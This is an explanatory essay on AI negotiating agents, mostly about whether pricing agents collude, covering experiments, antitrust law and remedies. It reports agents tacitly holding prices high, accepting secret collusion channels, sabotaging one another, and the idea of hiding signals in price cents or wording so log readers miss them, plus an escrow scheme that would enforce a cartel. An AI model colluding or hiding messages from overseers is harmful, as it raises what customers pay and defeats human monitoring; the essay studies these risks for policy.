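Hiding information from an agent hurts its user when the agent already knows too little. In Project Swap, after a five-minute chat with its user, an agent correctly predicted 61 percent of the time which of two books the user would prefer, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Anthropic found that the market fell short mainly because agents lacked information about their users, not because they traded badly. A hotel agent will find a better room if it knows the traveller is a light sleeper. It needs to know the traveller's tastes much more than the highest price they would pay.

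Better instructions have not worked well. Liu gave one model, Qwen3.5-9B, a checklist of its duties to the principal, which made no significant difference. Stricter instructions from an earlier benchmark reduced breaches, but the share of negotiations that ended in a deal fell from 59 to 26 percent, and the pass rate dropped by 7 points.

A fixed bargaining protocol could replace free conversation with a form that has fields only for a price and a few terms. That would remove the sentences in which agents reveal their limits or read hidden instructions, but it wouldn't necessarily improve their judgement. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* found that its agents' bargaining patterns persisted when they exchanged only structured offers. The form would also prevent any trade involving terms it doesn't include.

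A neutral program could go further and set the price itself. Suppose each side secretly submits its reservation price and the program picks the midpoint. If the traveller honestly submits $600 and the hotel $420, the price is $510. But the traveller can lower it to $460 by submitting $500, and the hotel can raise it to $580 by submitting $560. If both exaggerate like this, the traveller's figure is below the hotel's and there is no booking. Better rules can reduce the problem but not eliminate it. In 1983 the economists Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved that when each side's value is private and a worthwhile trade is possible but not certain, no voluntary procedure can secure every worthwhile trade without an outside subsidy.

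The bias towards first offers looks easier to fix. Ordinary code could stop the traveller's agent from accepting anything until it had three quotes or a deadline had passed, and then rank the quotes by price. This would remove the reward for answering first, but slow each booking slightly. The fix relies on the hotels' agents competing instead of acting together.

A check before the agent commits works well for rules that code can test. When Liu added one before steps that bind the principal, it prevented nearly all unauthorised agreements. It didn't stop disclosures, because it didn't inspect messages, and the overall pass rate did not improve significantly. Personal approval would be a better check on the price if the traveller also saw what comparable rooms cost that night.

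Finally, providers could disclose how well their agents bargain. The people in Project Deal had trouble judging this for themselves, which is an argument for independent tests. But nobody in these experiments was told how good their agent was before the bargaining began, so the effect of disclosure is unknown. A score based on completed deals would be misleading, because many deals in Liu's test involved a breach. A score based on the share of surplus captured would be more useful, but it would need frequent updates because providers change their models. Who could see the score would also matter, because a traveller could use it to choose a better agent, but a hotel that knew it was facing a weak one could open at a higher price.

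## Can negotiating agents collude?

A traveller's agent can collect quotes from several hotels and take the cheapest, but this helps only if the hotels compete. Suppose a second hotel across the street offers an identical room that also costs it $420 to provide. If both hotels' agents try to win the booking, they undercut each other until the price is close to $420, and the traveller keeps almost all of the $180 surplus. If both hold out for $590, the traveller keeps $10.

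Collusion is coordination between competitors, or their agents, that moves prices away from the competitive level. Two hotels can arrive at $590 in several ways, and not all of them are collusion:

- **Explicit agreement.** One agent writes "let's both hold $590 this month" and the other accepts.
- **Tacit coordination.** The agents never communicate, but each keeps its price high because it expects the other to answer a cut with a cut.
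- **Parallel behaviour.** Both hotels use the same model, which would choose $590 whatever the other hotel did.

### How two hotels can hold a price of $590

Suppose one traveller a day wants a room, and the two hotels both charge $590 and split the bookings equally. Each booking earns $590 − $420 = $170, so each hotel earns $85 a day on average. A hotel that drops its price to $589 wins that day's booking and earns $169. The other hotel then cuts its own price, and from the next day competition leaves neither hotel with any profit.

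The discount factor, δ, is the value today of a dollar the hotel would earn from the next day's booking. Holding the price is worth 85 + 85δ + 85δ² + … = 85/(1 − δ), and undercutting earns nearly 170 once. Holding is at least as good if 85/(1 − δ) ≥ 170, which means δ ≥ 0.5. Hotels that face each other every day have a discount factor close to 1. The honest booking between the traveller and the hotel needed a discount factor of 0.82 to 0.85, and those two may never meet again. Repetition therefore supports the cartel much better than the booking.

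A penalty for undercutting can sustain collusion even when the hotels compete for only one round. If a hotel loses an amount F whenever it undercuts, it earns $85 by holding the price and $170 − F by undercutting, so holding is better when F > $85. The tools that enforce honest deals can therefore also enforce a cartel.

Extra competitors make a cartel harder to sustain. With five hotels, each earns only $34 a day by holding the price, so preventing undercutting requires a discount factor of at least 0.8 or a penalty above $136. Slow detection also makes a cartel harder to sustain. With two hotels, if one takes two days to notice the other's price cut, the undercutter earns nearly $170 on both days, and the required discount factor is about 0.71.

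Price cuts are harder to detect in private bargaining than with posted prices. A hotel can advertise $590 while its agent accepts $560, and the other hotel sees only that its own room is empty. But the traveller's agent might expose the cut by showing the $560 offer to the other hotel in the hope of a better one.

### Pricing programs that never communicate

Economists found collusive pricing in simpler programs before anyone tried language models. In 2020, Calvano and three co-authors studied Q-learning, in which a program learns the most profitable prices by trial and error. Two such programs learned to charge more than the competitive price and to punish price cuts for several rounds. But Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) point out in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* that the programs needed long training and competitors could easily exploit them, so it was unclear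 whether businesses would use them.

Fish and colleagues repeated the experiment with GPT-4, which needs no such training. Two agents set prices for 300 rounds. Each saw both agents' prices and its own sales and profit. They could not exchange messages, and nobody told them how demand worked or that the competitor was software. Their main instruction was to maximise long-run profit.

The researchers ran this market 42 times, 21 with each of two instructions. Total profits came close to what a monopolist would earn when the instruction repeatedly emphasized profit. Prices were lower, but still above the competitive level, when the instruction included a reminder that a lower price usually sells more. Neither instruction contained any hint of collusion, so wording that a lawyer would approve without objection can change what customers pay.

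The agents also wrote plans for the next round. Of 239 sentences that mentioned a price war, 221 were closer in meaning to avoiding one than to starting one. To test whether the plans affected prices, the researchers restarted the runs from an earlier point and replaced an agent's plan with a sentence about avoiding price wars. The agents then set substantially higher prices. The main pricing results also held with GPT-5.2, a much newer model.

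Agents can also divide a market instead of raising prices in a shared one. In *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024), agents for two firms could each sell two products, and each tended to leave the other firm the product that firm could make more cheaply. Two hotels might do the same, with one taking business travellers and the other taking families.

### Why some of these cartels fall apart

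Both sellers in the main GPT-4 experiment used the same model. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) varied the sellers in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, using agents built mainly on DeepSeek-R1. A "patient" agent had instructions to maximise profit over a long period, and a "short-sighted" one mostly pursued immediate profit.

| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
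| Two short-sighted agents | About 0% |
| One patient, one short-sighted | 10% |
| Two agents, one with less data on past prices | 7% |
| One patient agent, one Q-learning program | 2% to 8% |
| One larger and one smaller model, both patient | 21% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |

Most of these results fit the hotel calculation, in which impatience, poor information and extra competitors all weaken a cartel, but the result for three agents does not. Differences between agents also may not protect customers. When a larger model was paired with a smaller one, the larger model led on price and the smaller one followed.

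The choice of model may matter more than any of these factors. Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, put four sellers in each market and tested eleven combinations of the cheapest models from four providers, running each combination 20 times for 200 rounds. In the last column below, 0% is the competitive profit and 100% is the profit of a monopolist that controls all four sellers.

| Four sellers | Average price | Share of the possible gain from collusion |
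|---|---|---|
| Competitive benchmark | 1.33 | 0% |
| Monopoly benchmark | 2.05 | 100% |
| All Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.91 | 79% |
| All Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 2.29 | 72% |
| All DeepSeek Flash | 1.51 | 24% |
| All GPT-5 nano | 2.62 | −15% |
| Two Gemini, two Claude | 2.08 | 92% |
| One of each | 1.41 | 2% |

The GPT sellers earned less than competitive profits because prices in most of their markets rose so high that customers stopped buying. The four DeepSeek sellers charged about 13 percent more than the competitive price, close to the 11 percent that Keppo and colleagues found with four sellers. The Claude sellers charged over 40 percent more than the competitive price. The fragility that Keppo and colleagues report may therefore be partly due to DeepSeek's models.

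Across all the combinations, markets with a mix of models were not significantly less collusive than markets with a single model. Profits in the market with one of each model were close to competitive levels, but Gemini and Claude colluded more together than either did in a single-model market.

Some of these high prices look more like habit than strategy. Gemini sellers opened at exactly 3.00 in all 220 cases, and Claude sellers opened at exactly 2.50 in all 220 of theirs. In four of the twenty all-Gemini runs, the sellers stayed at 3.00, where each earned less than half the competitive profit. After round 30, Gemini and Claude sellers responded to only about one in five new price cuts with a cut of their own. The hotel cartel depends on punishing price cuts, but a manager who noticed how rarely these agents retaliate could undercut them and keep the profit.

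Evidence from real markets is scarcer and mostly concerns older software. Lee cites a study of German petrol stations, in which profit margins rose after both stations in a local pair adopted pricing software but not when only one did.

### Agents that can talk to each other

Negotiating agents routinely exchange messages, so experiments without communication may understate the risk of collusion. *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (2025) simulated a market in which language models played both buyers and sellers, and each seller could message all the others once a round. Direct messages made the sellers more likely to collude. Groups that mixed models were not always less likely to collude, although Claude 3.7 Sonnet sellers compromised with buyers significantly more often than GPT-4.1 sellers did. In August 2026, Knudsen reported in *Testet KI-agenters «samarbeidsevner»*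 that agents in an Anthropic experiment had coordinated prices and sabotaged one another.

Agents often accept a secret channel when offered one. Zeng and Rudzicz (2026), in *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents*, offered twelve models a private line to one other player and told them it was unfair to the rest. Ten models accepted every time. Qwen2.5-72B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 always refused, but when the researchers described the same channel neutrally, Qwen accepted 58 percent of the time and Claude 100 percent. The models were playing a bluffing card game and a contest to gather apples, so the experiment provides little evidence about pricing, but it does suggest that a model that refuses to "fix prices" might still join a "rate alignment channel".

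Agents can also hide a message inside an ordinary one. In the early 1990s, the US Justice Department accused airlines of negotiating fares through the footnotes and expiry dates in a shared fare database. Hotel agents could send similar signals through the wording of a listing or the cents in a price, and a person reading the log might see nothing unusual.

### Purchasing agents that cap the price

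Buyers can collude as well. Suppose a hotel has one spare room each week, and two companies' purchasing agents both try to book it for a stay worth $600 to either company. If the agents bid against each other, the price rises towards $600. If they agree to offer at most $430 and share the bookings equally, each company gains (600 − 430) ÷ 2 = $85 a week on average, while a company that breaks the agreement by bidding $431 gains $169 once. The payoffs match those in the hotels' cartel, so the same discount factor and penalty sustain the buyers' agreement.

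A cartel of buyers that lowers the prices it pays still does harm, because suppliers who earn too little supply less. In 1948, the US Supreme Court ruled against sugar refiners who had agreed to pay farmers a uniform price for beets.

Joint purchasing, by contrast, is often lawful. The companies openly negotiate as a group, and a larger order can reduce the supplier's costs. The European Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors distinguish this from a buyer cartel, whose members fix what they will pay but still deal with the supplier separately. According to the guidelines, joint purchasing is unlikely to create market power if the group has no more than 15 percent of both the market where it buys and the market where it sells. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* reported in July 2026 that the US competition agencies were revising guidelines last issued in 2000.

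Purchasing agents could make this distinction harder to draw. If both companies use the same provider, its software could apply the same $430 ceiling to both, even if neither asked for it. A safer design would keep the two companies' limits separate, or have one agent tell the hotel that it is negotiating for both.

### When a high price is illegal

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US law against cartels, applies to a "contract, combination … or conspiracy" that restrains trade, so a plaintiff has to show an agreement. Under the per se rule, competitors who agree on prices break the law even if they can show that the agreement did no harm.

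High prices alone don't prove an agreement. The Third Circuit explained in *Cornish-Adebiyi v. Caesars Entertainment, Inc.* (2026) that firms in a market with few sellers may avoid price cuts simply because each knows the others would match them. A plaintiff who relies on matching prices also needs "plus factors", such as a motive to conspire or conduct that would make no sense in a competitive market. If two hotels' agents keep their prices at $590 only because each expects a cut to start a price war, a traveller probably has no claim under Section 1.

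EU law also covers "concerted practices", in which competitors knowingly cooperate without reaching an agreement, but it still requires some contact between them. In *Eturas* (2016), the EU's Court of Justice considered a message, sent to Lithuanian travel agencies through a shared booking system, which said the system would cap online discounts at 3 percent. The court ruled that judges could presume that an agency that knew of the message had taken part, unless the agency had distanced itself, for example by objecting. But sending the message was not enough to prove that an agency knew of it.

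Managers can clearly make an agreement through AI agents if they tell the agents to send the messages. The law is less clear if one hotel's agent writes "hold $590?", another hotel's agent replies "agreed", and no person at either hotel reads the exchange. A court would have to decide whether the hotels knew about the messages when only their software had processed them.

### Hotels that share pricing software

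Competitors that never contact each other may still send their data to the same software company. Lawyers call this a hub-and-spoke arrangement, with the company as the hub and its customers as the spokes. For it to be a price-fixing conspiracy, the customers must also have an agreement with one another, called the "rim".

Two US appeals courts have reached opposite results in cases about hotel software from the same company, Cendyn. In 2025, the Ninth Circuit upheld the dismissal of a claim about casino-hotels in Las Vegas. On 29 July 2026, the Third Circuit revived a claim about casino-hotels in Atlantic City, becoming the first federal appeals court to let an algorithmic price-fixing case survive a motion to dismiss, according to Arnold & Porter's *Leaving Las Vegas* (2026).

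The guests in the Atlantic City case allege that each hotel continuously sent its private prices and occupancy figures to Cendyn's program, Rainmaker, which combined the data and recommended a rate to each hotel. The hotels could override the recommendation but accepted it 90 percent of the time. In 2022 they rented 5 percent fewer rooms than in 2019 and charged 25 percent more. The court had to assume all this was true, but the guests still have to prove it.

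The court distinguished sharing data in this way from merely using the same tool. It quoted a former regulator's test: if it isn't okay for a man named Bob to collect every competitor's confidential pricing plans and then tell them all what to charge, it probably isn't okay for an algorithm either. Holland & Knight (2026) sees a consensus emerging among courts that claims can go ahead if the software pooled competitors' private data, and fail otherwise.

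By that standard, two hotels could lawfully buy the same negotiating agent if the provider kept their data apart, but the arrangement would be much riskier if the agent used one hotel's private $420 floor when bargaining for the other. Daniel Glad, the US Justice Department's acting head of criminal antitrust enforcement, described a less obvious route to collusion in his May 2026 speech *Old Crime, New Code*. He noted that most AI providers train on users' inputs by default, and argued that if competitors knew a model had learned from their confidential data, the model itself could become the hub.

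The US Justice Department's November 2025 settlement with RealPage, whose software recommends apartment rents, restricts the company's use of data but does not ban the software. RealPage may use only rental data at least twelve months old, may not report rents for areas smaller than a state, and must accept a court-appointed monitor.

California and New York have gone further. A California law in force since January 2026 covers software that two or more businesses use and that relies on competitors' data, even public data, to influence prices or other commercial terms. The law bans using such software as part of a conspiracy and forbids pressuring others to adopt the software's recommendations. It also lowers the bar for plaintiffs to get past a motion to dismiss. New York has banned landlords from setting rents with software that coordinates among them.

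### Who answers for an agent that nobody told to collude?

Glad argues that "intent travels with the human decision" to contribute to a system and rely on it. On this view, a manager who deploys an agent to make a deal with a competitor's agent is as responsible as one who makes the call personally. This doesn't settle the case of a manager who only told the agent to maximise profit and never read its messages. A prosecutor would struggle to show that this manager knew of any agreement. According to A&O Shearman's *US DOJ signals criminal risk for AI-powered pricing tools*, criminal law on pricing algorithms is also untested in court because a 2015 prosecution ended in a plea deal.

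A civil claim might be easier. The traveller could argue that if the law attributes an agent's bookings to the hotel, it should attribute the agent's price-fixing to the hotel too. But rules written for contracts don't bind a court applying competition law.

The European Commission's guidelines are stricter than Glad's approach. They treat an algorithm as under the firm's control, just as an employee is, so the firm is liable for what it does. For outside contractors, the Court of Justice held in *VM Remonts* (2016) that a firm can be liable if it could reasonably have foreseen the contractor's collusion and accepted the risk. If courts extended that test to agents run by outside providers, a hotel would find it harder each year to claim it could not have foreseen collusion, because researchers keep publishing examples of it.

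Finding out which sellers profited may not identify which ones raised the price. In Lee's mixed markets, the Gemini sellers did the most to keep prices high, but the DeepSeek and Claude sellers earned more by charging slightly less.

### Cartels that code enforces

Courts refuse to enforce cartel agreements. If one hotel breaks a promise to keep its price at $590, the other cannot sue, so cartels have had to rely on repeated dealings and private threats.

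An escrow program could provide the missing penalty. Each hotel might deposit $100, and the program would read both hotels' published rates. If one hotel's rate fell below $590, the program would pay that hotel's deposit to the other. Since the $100 penalty is more than the $85 gain, neither hotel would benefit from cutting its published rate below $590, even for a single night. The program would not detect a private $560 deal unless the hotels also gave it their signed checkouts.

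A regulator might be unable to stop a program that nobody can alter, but it could still fine the hotels, and the program would be excellent evidence of an agreement. A hotel gains an average of $85 a day from the cartel, so if regulators catch one cartel in five, a hotel's fine must exceed $425 for every day the cartel lasted to deter it from joining.

### Which remedies would work?

Keeping logs of agents' messages is the best remedy for explicit agreements to collude. Glad expects software to leave more evidence than a traditional cartel, because each query and change of settings is recorded. More people may also see the evidence, including engineers and data scientists, and the Justice Department now pays whistleblowers, with a first reward of $1 million in January 2026. But somebody has to keep the logs, and payment protocols such as AP2 don't record the bargaining.

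Searching logs for suspicious words would be an unreliable way to detect collusion. In Lee's experiment, DeepSeek's notes mentioned collusion in 34 percent of rounds, more than any other model's, yet its markets were far more competitive than Claude's or Gemini's. GPT's notes mentioned it in 0.1 percent of rounds, but the all-GPT markets had the highest prices.

Companies could test agents before deployment, as Lee did, but the results depend on which other sellers are in the test. A Claude agent that kept prices high when competing with copies of itself might price competitively in a market with one agent from each model. Fish and colleagues' results show that a small change to the instructions can change the outcome, so companies would have to test the exact version they use and repeat the test after each update.

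Telling agents not to collude has had mixed results. Keppo and colleagues found that such instructions affected GPT-5-mini agents. Lee cites a 2026 experiment by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues in which a ban in the instructions did not reduce collusion but outside enforcement did. That experiment also included GPT-5-mini, but its firms chose quantities instead of prices, which may explain the different result. A company that relies on an instruction alone takes a considerable risk.

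A hotel would lose little by limiting who its agent can communicate with, since the agent has to talk to travellers but seldom to other hotels. Ordinary code could block known competitors, although a competitor's agent could pose as a traveller and ask for a quote. These limits wouldn't prevent tacit coordination, which needs no messages. Restricting data about competitors' prices might prevent it, since prices rose much less in Keppo and colleagues' experiment when one agent had less of this data. But travellers need published prices to compare hotels.

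Market monitoring can detect high prices whatever their cause. A regulator could compare prices before and after competing hotels adopt the same software, as economists did with German petrol stations. But a rate of $590 might reflect a busy weekend, and a high price set without an agreement is usually legal, so monitoring mainly helps investigators decide whose logs to request.

The traveller's agent can guard against collusion by asking more hotels for quotes. If two hotels refuse to go below $590 and a third offers $500, the traveller saves $90 whether or not anyone proves that the first two colluded. This protection disappears if the third hotel uses the same pricing software and follows its recommendation.
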